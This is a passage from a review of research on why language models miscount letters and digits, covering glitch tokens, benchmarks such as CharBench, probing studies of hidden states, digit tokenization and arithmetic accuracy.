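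A poor probe score is not enough to identify an unlearned spelling either, as the case of Amber showed.

### Are these tokens too rare to matter?

Glitch tokens probably matter little in most everyday uses. Tang and colleagues looked for them in four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Even by their broad definition, only 1.9% of the test items contained one, though the share was 7.6% for programming. Their method replaced a token in 489 cases, which corrected only five answers and made two others wrong.

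Glitch tokens matter more when a task depends on the exact string. Tang and colleagues put 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models into questions about named things, sentences to copy and names in program code. The original models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. One model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as an icon library when the name contained a space.

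Rare tokens are useful for studying spelling reports. With a common word like "strawberry", researchers cannot easily tell whether an answer rests on learned letters. But if a token never occurred in training, the model cannot have learned its letters from that token, so a fluent spelling of it must come from something else. Researchers can show that the spelling is missing by giving the model the same string in familiar pieces. If the model misspells the single token but spells the string correctly in pieces, the mistake was due to the unfamiliar token and not to the task.

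## Why models miscount letters

A model can give the wrong number of r's in "strawberry" for different reasons. It may not have learned which letters its tokens contain. It may have learned the letters but fail to add them up. Or its internal vectors may encode the right count, but something else determines the answer.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| | Unknown letters | Failed counting | Unused count |
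|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are most common | In tokens the model cannot spell | When there is more to count | When the right count is not the model's usual answer |
| Putting each letter in its own token | Removes most errors | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |
| Counting repeated symbols, as in "a, a, a" | Causes no trouble | Also goes wrong | Can go either way |
| A probe for the right count | Does poorly | Does poorly when the answer is wrong | Does well even when the answer is wrong |

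One model can have several of these problems. It may misspell rare tokens and also miscount the letters of common ones.

Tokenization could contribute to miscounting in more than one way. The model may have trouble identifying the letters in a long token, and when a word is split into many tokens, the model has more letter counts to add. If the splits are the main cause, errors should depend more on how a word is split than on the word itself.

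### Which words cause errors

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) looked for such patterns in the answers of seven models. They took 175,000 strings from the MiniPile text collection, balanced across lengths of four to ten characters, and turned them into questions that a program could mark. Two kinds of question involve counting, either how many times a given character occurs in a string or how many different characters the string contains. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the string out first.

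On average, the models were 77.3% accurate at counting occurrences of a character and 48.0% accurate at counting different characters. For occurrences, Uzan and Pinter also calculated how strongly a right answer correlated with various properties of the string. A coefficient of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative one means accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Model | Accuracy | True count | Word length | Number of tokens | Characters per token |
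|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | −0.340 | −0.099 | 0.009 | −0.083 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | −0.359 | −0.194 | −0.015 | −0.175 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | −0.478 | −0.242 | −0.035 | −0.183 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | −0.228 | −0.201 | −0.067 | −0.106 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | −0.205 | −0.125 | −0.025 | −0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | −0.531 | −0.240 | −0.106 | −0.099 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | −0.011 | −0.364 | −0.099 | −0.219 |
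| Average | 77.3% | −0.307 | −0.209 | −0.048 | −0.136 |

In six of the seven models, errors are much more closely related to how many times the letter occurs than to the number of tokens. The exception is Llama-3.3-70B, whose errors are related to word length. It also did worse than Mistral-7B, which is a tenth of its size.

Even the clearest correlations are modest. For GPT-4o, the true count accounts for about 12% of the variation (the square of the correlation coefficient), and the number of tokens accounts for almost none. Strings of at most ten characters don't differ much in their number of tokens, which makes a strong correlation with it harder to find. Characters per token has a somewhat larger coefficient, but this may partly reflect word length, since longer words also tend to have longer tokens.

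Accuracy could fall as the true count rises either because models try to count and fail or because they don't use a count. In strings this short, most letters occur only once. A model that tends to answer "1" will be right about those letters and wrong about the rest, so its accuracy will fall as the true count rises even if it never tries to count. Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to answer too low in this task, which is consistent with both explanations.

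A similar shortcut could explain some of the results for counting distinct characters. Several models did much better when a large share of a string's characters were distinct, with correlations above 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models. When no character repeats, the number of distinct characters equals the length of the string, so a model that gives the length will be right. For "strawberry", that model would answer ten instead of eight.

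#### Separating length from tokens

Longer words usually have more tokens, so the effect of one property can look like the effect of the other in a simple correlation. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, separated the two in a related task. They tested Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players look for words made only from seven given letters, one of them compulsory. They recorded how often the models found each of 2,007 words.

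Let s be a word's success rate, ℓ its length and t its number of tokens. The partial correlation of success with length, with the number of tokens held constant, is

r(s, ℓ | t) = (r(s, ℓ) − r(s, t) · r(ℓ, t)) / √((1 − r(s, t)²)(1 − r(ℓ, t)²))

Swapping ℓ and t gives the corresponding figure for tokens. The results were:

| Models | Length, with tokens held constant | Tokens, with length held constant |
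|---|---|---|
| All 39 configurations | −0.446 | −0.110 |
| Qwen3 only | −0.399 | −0.004 |

The Qwen3 figures are more reliable because Tuck and Verma used the Qwen3 tokenizer to count tokens for every model. Comparing words of equal length gives a similar result. Across all configurations, the models found 30.7% of single-token four-letter words and 29.7% of two-token ones. The gap was larger for five-letter words, 27.1% against 21.9%, so splitting a word into tokens may have a small effect at some lengths.

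Finding words is a different task from counting letters, and long words may be harder to find just because they are rarer. The study is better evidence against the explanation that models don't know which letters a word contains, since Tuck and Verma report that none of the models' final answers used a letter outside the permitted seven. However, the models missed many common words with repeated letters. They failed to find "ammo" 94% of the time, although about 90% of human players found it. Tuck and Verma suggest that models give unusual letter patterns too low a probability, but they did not test this hypothesis.

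### Giving the model separate letters

If a model miscounts because it doesn't know which letters its tokens contain, giving it one token per letter should help. *LLM The Genius Paradox* tested this on nine models, whose accuracy at counting a letter in ordinary words ranged from 27.2% for DeepSeek V2 to 82.4% for GPT-4o. The researchers separated the letters with dashes, spaces or commas, and also gave models the words directly as single-character tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

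They concluded that tokenization does not cause the errors. The result is evidence that missing spelling information is not the only problem, because a model that receives "r" as its own token does not need to recall the spelling. But models rarely see words split into single letters during training, and the unfamiliar format may reduce accuracy as much as the extra information improves it. Uzan and Pinter make a similar objection to experiments that alter the input string.

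The film review test doesn't show that models can count characters. The researchers tried to show that models can handle separate characters by asking them whether reviews were positive or negative, and accuracy dropped only slightly when the reviews were split into characters. But a model can recognize "t e r r i b l e" as a negative word without keeping track of its letters. Yang and colleagues' word recovery experiments, described earlier, found that models rebuild words from single characters and use the rebuilt words to answer.

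The study also tested a theory that letters are harder to count in words with more distinct letters, because the size of a model's embeddings limits how many kinds of item it can distinguish. It tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on sets of 500 words in which either the length or the number of distinct letters stayed fixed. The models were no less accurate on words with more distinct letters, but their accuracy fell clearly once words reached about ten letters.

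#### Programs and extra training

Models trained for programming were no better than general ones when they answered directly, but they solved the tasks when asked for Python code. This shows that they understood the question, but not that they knew the letters. A model can copy the word into a program as a single token and call count("r") on it, and Python then works on the actual characters.

Extra training on letter counting raised Llama 3's accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and its accuracy at giving word length fell from 74.6% to 64.4%. If the training had mainly taught the model how its tokens are spelled, these other tasks should also have improved. The training answers included written reasoning, so the model may instead have learned a procedure for one kind of question.

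### Counting repeated symbols

A test that requires no spelling can show whether models have trouble with counting itself. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Stanford, May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model versions to count the items in sequences such as "a, a, a, a" without tools such as a counting program.

For each sequence length L, starting at 32, Dai and Fan drew 16 true counts x₁ to x₁₆ at random from between 0.8L and 1.2L. With x̂ₖ for the model's answer to the k-th sequence, they calculated the average error as a share of L:

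error(L) = (1/16) × Σ |x̂ₖ − xₖ| / L, summed over k = 1, …, 16

If the average error was below 5% of the sequence length L, they moved on to longer sequences. Otherwise they narrowed down the point at which the model failed. At L = 32, the threshold allows an average error of up to 1.6 items, so a model can pass without counting exactly, but not by giving the same number every time.

Every model failed at some length, usually far below the amount of text it could accept. Newer models often handled longer text before failing. The failures were sudden. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, stayed close to the true count and then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from them.

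Dai and Fan examined this change inside Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items and then defaulted to answers such as 60 and 100. A single direction in the model's hidden states tracked the true count until its answers went wrong. They also replaced hidden states from a ten-item sequence with states from sequences of other lengths, which changed the model's answer. Replacing the states at the repeated symbols worked best around the middle of the model's 62 layers, while replacing only the state just before the answer worked in late layers. This is good evidence that the model carries a count from the symbols to its answer and uses it.

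These results confirm that counting can fail without any spelling problem, but they don't explain most errors on ordinary words. A model that can count 26 a's should be able to add up three r's. With a word, it first has to work out how many r's each token contains, ignoring the other letters. On the long sequences, the right count also disappears from the hidden states that Dai and Fan examined, which wouldn't be expected if the model had the count but didn't use it.

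### Looking for the count inside the model

Datta and colleagues argue that, when counting letters in words, models "frequently compute the correct answer internally". According to the paper's title, models encode the count early and suppress it late. The models studied had two to nine billion parameters, and some were trained to follow instructions.

Accuracy on the 10,000 balanced prompts was close to guessing. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost every time, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over "1", "2" and "3". Most of the instruction-following versions switched between "1" and "2" and reached about 40% accuracy. Larger models were no more accurate.

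The test is balanced, so a model that tends to answer "1" gains no advantage from doing so. This may partly explain why accuracy is so much lower than in CharBench, where even Mistral-7B reached 71.7%, though the models and prompts also differ.

Datta and colleagues report that accuracy was lower for words with more tokens, which seems to conflict with CharBench. But words with more tokens are usually longer, so a given letter tends to appear in them more times. A model that always answers "1" will therefore do worse on them even if the splits have no effect.

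To find out what the models encoded, the researchers trained a separate linear probe, which computes only weighted sums, for each letter. The training and test words came from Wiktionary, with up to 1,000 words for each count, including zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on where the probe took the hidden state from:

| Position | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each token | The letter's count in that token | Above 90% in the first layers |
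| Last token of the word | Its count in the whole word | Mostly above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Its count in the whole word | Below 80% |

A probe could decode the correct count from earlier layers even when the model's answer was wrong. At the end of the prompt, the probe still did far better than the model.

#### Does the model do the counting?

A successful probe does not prove that the model has counted anything. If a word is a single token, its number of r's is a fixed fact about that token, which the model may have stored during training. If a word has several tokens, its count is the sum of the tokens' counts, as Boman's result shows, and a linear probe can do that addition itself. The probe could therefore succeed whenever the last hidden state contains information about each token, even if the model has never combined that information into a total.

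Datta and colleagues did not run control tasks to measure how much the probes themselves contributed to the scores. They argue that memorization cannot explain the scores because they tested each probe only on new words and tokens, and because the probes were too simple to memorize much.

The argument is convincing for single tokens but less so for whole words, because different words can share a token. "Strawberry" and "blackberry", for example, can both contain the token "berry". If "blackberry" is in the training set, the probe may learn that "berry" adds two r's and use this for "strawberry", even if no word appears in both the training and test sets.

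The probe could also use clues such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter. Sato and Sasano found that length accounted for part of a probe's success at detecting letters. Datta and colleagues did not match the words for length or keep related words such as "berry" and "berries" apart. A probe given random vectors, or one trained on equally long words, would show how much these clues matter. Accuracy above 90% on new tokens is probably too high for these clues to explain fully, but they make it harder to tell how much of it reflects a count inside the model.

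#### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

For the other half of their claim, Datta and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. It takes a hidden state from partway through the model and applies the step that normally turns the final state into probabilities. The result is a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped there. At each layer, they measured the gap

Δₚ = P(the answer the model finally gives) − P(the correct answer)

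and took an increase as a sign of suppression. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, increased the gap by about 7.5 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer added about 4 points, and the last layer's attention heads and MLP added about 9 and 8.

They averaged these figures over roughly 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. The model gives the answer with the highest probability, so the final gap on each of these prompts must be positive. If both numbers start with a probability near zero, the gap must therefore grow somewhere, even if no layer suppresses the correct count. Including prompts the model answered correctly would not help with this measure, because the model's answer and the correct count would be the same number and the gap would always be zero.

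A better test would track the probability of "1" across all prompts. If Qwen's last layers raise it regardless of the word, they are adding a habitual answer. This makes the correct answer less likely when it is 2 or 3 and more likely when it is 1. This reading fits Datta and colleagues' description of the last layer as strengthening each model's usual way of answering. They did not remove the suspected parts to see whether the models would then count correctly.

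#### Does any part carry the count to the answer?

They also searched for attention heads that move the count from the word to the end of the prompt. An attention head is one of the parts of a layer that draw information from other positions. Using the swap between "ada" and "apple" described earlier, they inserted one head's output at a time and measured how far the model moved towards the answer for "apple". Writing Δ for how strongly the model prefers that answer over the other counts, the effect is

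restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_ada) / (Δ_apple − Δ_ada)

A value of 0 means that the inserted output made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the full preference.

No layer's attention had a strong and consistent effect. Most effects were below 5% and scattered over many layers. Some individual heads had larger effects, but the researchers found no recognizable pattern in what those heads attended to. One head in Qwen's last layer moved the model away from the right answer by about 10% to 15%.

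Datta and colleagues suggest that many attention heads each carry a small part of the information, which would explain why the count is weaker at the end of the prompt. The result fits equally well with the model never completing a count. When a model counted repeated symbols, Dai and Fan could change its answer by replacing its hidden states with those for another count. For letters, the evidence shows that models encode a good deal about what their tokens contain, but it doesn't show that they work out the total and then reject it.

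#### Stronger evidence from lists

Better controls are available for a neighbouring task. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models how many words were in lists of 3 to 15 items. For each model, they looked at the lists it had miscounted and tried to decode the right number from the hidden state at the point where it answers:

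| What the probe predicted on wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right count | 85% to 96% |
| The right count, after training on shuffled labels | About 7% |
| The number the model actually gave | 40% to 76% |

Here the probe decodes the count at the answer position itself, much better than simple guessing or memorization could explain. Always guessing the most common correct count would have scored only 11% to 26%. A probe trained only on lists of up to ten items failed on longer ones, so the hidden states do not seem to contain a counter that continues indefinitely.

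The errors don't look like the result of gradually losing count either. Qwen2.5-32B was right about every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven. When the correct count was odd, it often gave a neighboring even number. Lists of random strings were easier for all seven models than lists of common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. The random strings were also more distinctive, so the comparison doesn't rule out every effect of tokenization.

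Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct these errors by reversing and halving the output of a late MLP. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar errors. When they applied the change to all the lists in Qwen2.5-32B, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. The late layers clearly influence the answer, but they are not simply suppressing a correct count that the model would otherwise give.

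### Writing the letters out first

Models count much better when they can write before they answer. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, GPT-4o came close to 100% on all four word tasks when it reasoned step by step. Several reasoning methods helped all the models, and the most consistent was sampling several attempts and taking the most common answer. Some models also did much better when they could answer freely than when they had to give only a number, apparently because they sometimes reasoned without being asked.

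Writing a word out gives the model separate letters to refer to and also lets it number the r's as it goes. If it writes "r1, r2, r3", the last number is the answer. The separators in the same study gave the model separate letters without the numbering, and they did not help. This suggests that the written counting matters as well as the spelling.

Models also count the items in a list more accurately when they write them out first, even though the items are visible from the start. When Ait Hou and colleagues had models do this, accuracy rose to 98–100% for Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B. OLMo 2 32B had counted only 30% of the lists of common words correctly in the main test, but it now reached 100% on lists of even length and 97% on lists of odd length.

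Training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will count this way. A version of Qwen 32B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 45% on lists of common words, while the ordinary version scored 70%. Dai and Fan found that, on repeated symbols, reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as ordinary versions but improved little and sometimes did worse. A model that writes out several hundred identical symbols has many more chances to lose its place than one that writes out ten letters.

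The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the model. Tuck and Verma found that letting Claude Haiku 4.5 think first raised its best F1 score on the Spelling Bee puzzles from 36 to 68 out of 100. Qwen3-14B also improved with thinking, but its results got worse as its token allowance increased.

Changing the model's input could make some of this writing unnecessary. Models with Rabe and colleagues' spelling-aware embeddings, and byte-level models such as ByT5, get information about the letters directly. If models miscounted only because they didn't know the letters in their tokens, these models should count well without spelling anything out. They would still have to add up the letters and use the result, so any remaining errors would be evidence for one of the other explanations.

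### Results for newer models

Many of the letter-counting results above come from old models. The newest models in CharBench and in Datta and colleagues' study date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the leading chatbots of late 2026 count letters.

Tang and colleagues' 2026 tests of single tokens add to the evidence from the mistakes that Rabe and colleagues documented in January 2026. Their figures imply that Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B gave the right length for about 97% of the tokens they could repeat and spell. The tests did not cover how often a particular letter occurs in a token.

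Dai and Fan's May 2026 results, which include more recent commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, show that newer models can often count longer sequences of symbols before they fail. Those sequences are much longer than any English word.

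## Finding the position of a letter or digit

A model can report that "strawberry" contains an e using only the fact that one of the word's tokens does. To report that e is the seventh letter, it also needs the order of the letters inside that token and the number of letters in every token before it.

Suppose the tokens of a word have lengths ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The k-th letter is in the first token j for which

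ℓ₁ + … + ℓⱼ ≥ k

and its place inside that token is

k − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓⱼ₋₁)

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" like this:

| Token | Length | Letters of the word |
|---|---|---|
| str | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| aw | 2 | 4 and 5 |
| berry | 5 | 6 to 10 |

The seventh letter is therefore in "berry", at place 7 − (3 + 2) = 2, which is e.

Suppose a model is asked for the seventh letter of "strawberry", which is split into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The correct answer is "e", the second letter of "berry". If the model treats "str" as having four letters, it will look for the first letter of "berry" and answer "b", even if it can spell "berry". If it has the lengths right but doesn't know the order of the letters in "berry", it can't choose between b, e, r and y. Neither problem would stop it from counting the r's in each token and adding them up.

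GPT-4o usually receives the word and the space before it as a single token, so there are no earlier token lengths to add up. Instead, it needs information about the order of all ten letters. This may be harder, since Hiraoka and Inui's probes on embeddings became less accurate with each letter after the first.

### Position questions in CharBench

Uzan and Pinter also asked their seven models where a character first or last occurs in a string, counting from 0. For the r in "strawberry", the answers are 2 and 8. The last column pair in this table gives the correlation between a right answer and the length of the token that contains the character:

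| Model | First occurrence | Last occurrence | Correlation, first | Correlation, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 63.1% | −0.245 | −0.259 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.9% | 38.7% | −0.291 | −0.242 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 54.2% | 41.0% | −0.317 | −0.267 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 27.1% | −0.242 | −0.161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.1% | 20.7% | −0.275 | −0.080 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.0% | 20.7% | −0.194 | −0.010 |
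| Mistral-7B | 20.8% | 15.9% | −0.048 | −0.019 |
| Average | 43.6% | 32.4% | −0.230 | −0.148 |

The same models averaged 77.3% when they counted how often a character occurs. Guessing a random position in each string would be right about 15.7% of the time, given the mix of string lengths. Mistral-7B did no better than random guessing at finding a character's last occurrence.

Part of the gap may come from numbering positions from 0. A model that finds the right letter but counts from 1 gives a wrong answer, and this mistake can't affect the counting questions. Uzan and Pinter found that models tended to answer too high when asked for the last occurrence. Counting from 1 would produce that error, but so would other mistakes.

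GPT-4o's accuracy falls as the token containing the character gets longer, but it hardly varies with the number of tokens in the word (correlations of 0.059 and 0.020). Word length cannot explain the whole effect of token length, although long tokens tend to occur in long words. If it did, the correlation between accuracy and token length would equal the correlation between accuracy and word length multiplied by the correlation between the two lengths, so it could not be stronger than the correlation with word length. For first occurrences, GPT-4o's accuracy has a correlation of −0.245 with token length and −0.136 with word length.

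Accuracy on position questions was most closely related to this token's length in only four of the 14 combinations of model and task, including GPT-4o's, although Uzan and Pinter call length the most closely related property. For several weaker models, accuracy depended more on where the character was. GPT-4o-mini did best on first occurrences near the start of a string and on last occurrences near the end. A model would show this pattern if it answered with a low number for "first" and a high one for "last". Most models also failed many of the same last-occurrence questions, as they would if they shared this habit, whereas their counting errors hardly overlapped. The evidence that long tokens make characters harder to locate is therefore strongest for the models that locate letters fairly often.

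### How tokenizers group digits

Number tokens are more regular than word tokens. Many tokenizers cut a number into groups of three digits, starting from either end. For 1234567 the results are:

| Direction | Tokens | What the tokens contribute to the value |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123, 456, 7 | 123 × 10,000 + 456 × 10 + 7 |
| From the right | 1, 234, 567 | 1 × 1,000,000 + 234 × 1,000 + 567 |

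Adding an 8 to the end of 1234567 and grouping from the left gives 123, 456 and 78. The token 456 then stands for 45,600 instead of 4,560, so a model needs the number of digits that follow a token to work out its value. With grouping from the right, the last token always counts ones, the token before it thousands, and the one before that millions.

Grouping from the left, however, is more convenient for finding the k-th digit from the left. For example, the fifth digit is always the second digit of the second token. With grouping from the right, the fifth digit is the first digit of the third token in 1|234|567 but the last digit of the second token in 12|345|678.

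Older tokenizers, such as GPT-3's, merged digits by frequency, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not. Developers have mostly replaced this with fixed rules:

| Rule | Models |
|---|---|
| One digit per token | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 |
| Groups of up to three, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 |
| Groups of up to three, from the right | Trinity Large |

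*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's recent open models also have a token for every number of one to three digits. Olmo3 mainly uses three-digit groups too, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026). Here again, a token's ID number doesn't show which characters the token contains. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists "10" as the single token 605 in Llama 3, but as separate tokens for the 1 and the 0 in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

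Anthropic does not publish the boundaries between Claude's tokens, but it offers a service that estimates how many tokens a text contains. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used it on numbers of one to 40 digits with two Claude models. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after that. This fits groups of three counted from the left or from the right equally well, because either way the number of groups is the number of digits divided by three, rounded up.

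### Digit grouping and addition

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested whether grouping digits from the left or from the right affects arithmetic. Singh and Strouse gave GPT models 90 addition problems, with eight solved examples in every prompt. The numbers had seven to nine digits, so each took three tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left. Singh and Strouse made them group from the right by adding commas, as in 8,302,080, because the tokenizer never joins a comma to a digit.

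| Model (March 2023 versions) | No commas, groups from the left | Commas, groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs in place of the commas, so the familiarity of commas in numbers does not explain the improvement. Singh and Strouse also tested whether it came from the extra computation that additional tokens give a model before it answers. They tried separators that kept the digits grouped from the left, and extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, but neither closed the gap.

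One of their problems shows what may go wrong:

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

In the second version, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same place: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In the first version, 830 + 352 plus a carried 1 is 1183, so the model has to write 118 as one token and start the next with the 3.

On a larger set of 1,300 problems without commas, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer about 94% of the time when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers in the question. When the answer was longer, as in the example, accuracy fell to 8.25%. Nearly all of these wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth, which starts the second token, wrong. The number of carries in a problem made no clear difference.

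GPT-3.5 could evidently identify the digits in its tokens. When the examples showed how to rewrite a problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the commas were already there. To turn 830|208|0 into 8,302,080, it had to split the tokens and regroup their digits correctly. Its mistakes when it worked without commas were therefore mainly in the arithmetic.

The gap narrowed in GPT-4's June 2023 version but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, but the result has influenced newer tokenizers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites it as the reason Trinity Large groups digits from the right.

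### Retrieving digits and counting them

*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on addition, where the digits of the answer are not in the question, and also on tasks that require no arithmetic. One asks for the digit at a given position, counting from 0, so the digit at position 4 of 50404 is 4. Another asks how many digits a number has. The researchers used 1,000 questions for each task and number length, with numbers of up to 100 digits in the easier tasks, and told the models to answer without tools or written working.

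GPT-4o retrieved digits well from short numbers, but in the longest range it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Qwen2 gave the right length for almost all the shortest integers, about half of those in the next range, and fewer than 5% in the two longest ranges.

Models also seemed to make little use of length when comparing integers. The integer with more digits is always larger, yet the models chose the larger number more reliably when both had the same length and started with the same digits.

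Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of all their tasks. The model improved on many of them and matched or beat GPT-4o on several, including adding decimals, but it gained little on the digit tasks.

#### Telling a digit error from an arithmetic error

If a model answers 823 when the correct sum is 833, it may have misidentified a digit, lined up the digits wrongly or added them wrongly. Several of the Number Cookbook tasks help to separate these causes. The "digit add" task rules out forgotten carries as a source of error because the model adds two numbers place by place without carrying, so 12345 and 34567 give 46802.

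The researchers also scored digits and answer length separately. In long integer additions, GPT-4o's answers were usually about the right length but contained more and more wrong digits. When it picked the larger of two decimals, its errors in the longest range were mainly in length, with answers off by about 30 to 60 digits.

Researchers who asked Qwen2 and GPT-4o for the larger of two integers concluded that the models always copied the number correctly when they picked the right one, so the errors came from the comparison. As with glitch tokens, correct copying is only weak evidence that the models knew the characters.

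*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) describes NumericBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models have to find and use numbers inside ordinary passages. According to Ni, scores on the Number Cookbook's isolated tasks do not reliably predict scores on NumericBench. A model that can name the fifth digit of a bare number may still make mistakes when the number is part of a document.

### Digits inside number tokens

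Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for separate digits in the hidden states of two models. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit. Their probes placed the ten digits at equal distances around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. The digit t corresponds to the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

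A separate probe for each digit place was trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. From the third layer upwards, the probes recovered every digit of a number an average of 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. A probe that had to give the whole number at once was right less than 1% of the time.

They repeated the test with the numbers written in other bases, and accuracy was usually below 20%. Base 9 digits determine a number just as well as base 10 digits, so if the probes relied only on the number's value, they should have been about equally accurate in both. The models seem to encode the base 10 digits that people actually write.

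To test whether Llama 3 uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and reversed the part of the hidden state that encoded one digit. This moves the digit halfway round the circle, from 7 to 2, so the answer should become 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit's place, and came close in about half. A random number would be right 0.1% of the time. The encoded digits therefore affect the answer, though the failures suggest that the model also uses other information, or has already passed on some of the digit information by the edited layer.

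Llama 3's mistakes in addition fit this account too. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which was often not the last. If the model added approximate values, most wrong answers would be close to the right one, such as 834 for 833. These results do not show whether the model misread a digit or added it wrongly.

The embeddings already contain some information about digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested linear probes on the tokens for numbers below 1,000. In GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the probes scored above 99% at predicting the last digit (the remainder after dividing by 10), on a scale where 0% is chance. They did no better than chance at predicting the remainder after dividing by 7. Digits are probably easier to learn than letters because there are only about a thousand of these number tokens, each with at most three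 characters.

Embeddings may encode the digits of longer number tokens less well. In another experiment in the same paper, a model learned to add six-digit numbers split into three-digit tokens, and its embeddings encoded the last digit. When most six-digit numbers were single tokens, probes did not find the last digit in the embeddings.

A model can also encode the correct digit of an answer and still write a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) decoded both the model's output digit and the correct digit from hidden states during three-digit arithmetic, with similar accuracy. The two digits are the same when the model is right, so only its wrong answers can show whether it encodes the correct digit separately.

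### Do single-digit tokens solve the problem?

If every digit has its own token, a model no longer has to learn which digits a token contains. The k-th digit of a number is then its k-th token.

One-digit tokens can also make arithmetic easier. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step, while Gemma 2, which uses one-digit tokens, only has to produce the 5 first. When Yang and colleagues trained 900-million-parameter models from scratch on addition and multiplication, one-digit tokens gave the best results and three-digit tokens did poorly. In a three-billion-parameter model, two-digit tokens caught up on integer addition, but three-digit tokens still did worse.

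One-digit tokens are not always best, even for arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared them with a design that gives each number a single, specially built embedding. In the setting where both designs sorted numbers best, the single embedding reached 98.0% accuracy and one-digit tokens reached 92.7%.

To find a position, the model still has to count. Qwen models give each digit its own token, so Qwen2 could have found an integer's length by counting tokens, but it failed on nearly all the long integers. A lack of knowledge about the digits cannot explain this, because an integer's length does not depend on which digits it contains.

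A model that can count the items in a list may still fail to find an item by its position. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters almost always counted correctly in lists of up to 20 items. Models still struggled to locate the last few items of a list by position.

A digit's place value also depends on its position. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) probed models such as LLaMA-2 for the value of the digits received so far. Accuracy fell significantly as the number grew longer, even though LLaMA-2 receives each digit as a separate token.

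Grouping digits in threes gives the model fewer tokens to count but adds a step. To find the 29th digit of a 40-digit number, a model with single-digit tokens has to find the 29th of 40 tokens. With digits grouped in threes from the left, it has to find the tenth of 14 tokens and then recall that token's second digit. Yang and colleagues compared tokenizers only on arithmetic, so their results do not show which task is easier.

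Newer models may have less trouble with numbers of this size, since *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count between 320 and 424 items before it failed. A model that can write before it answers can also list the digits with their positions, as it can with letters.

Developers cannot easily switch a trained model to single digits. When Yang and colleagues changed how Llama-3.1-8B received numbers and then fine-tuned it, it did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. Ni's survey also finds that such changes often fail on trained models, and that fine-tuning on varied number problems or giving the model more help while it answers is more reliable.

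## Which false spelling reports are confabulations

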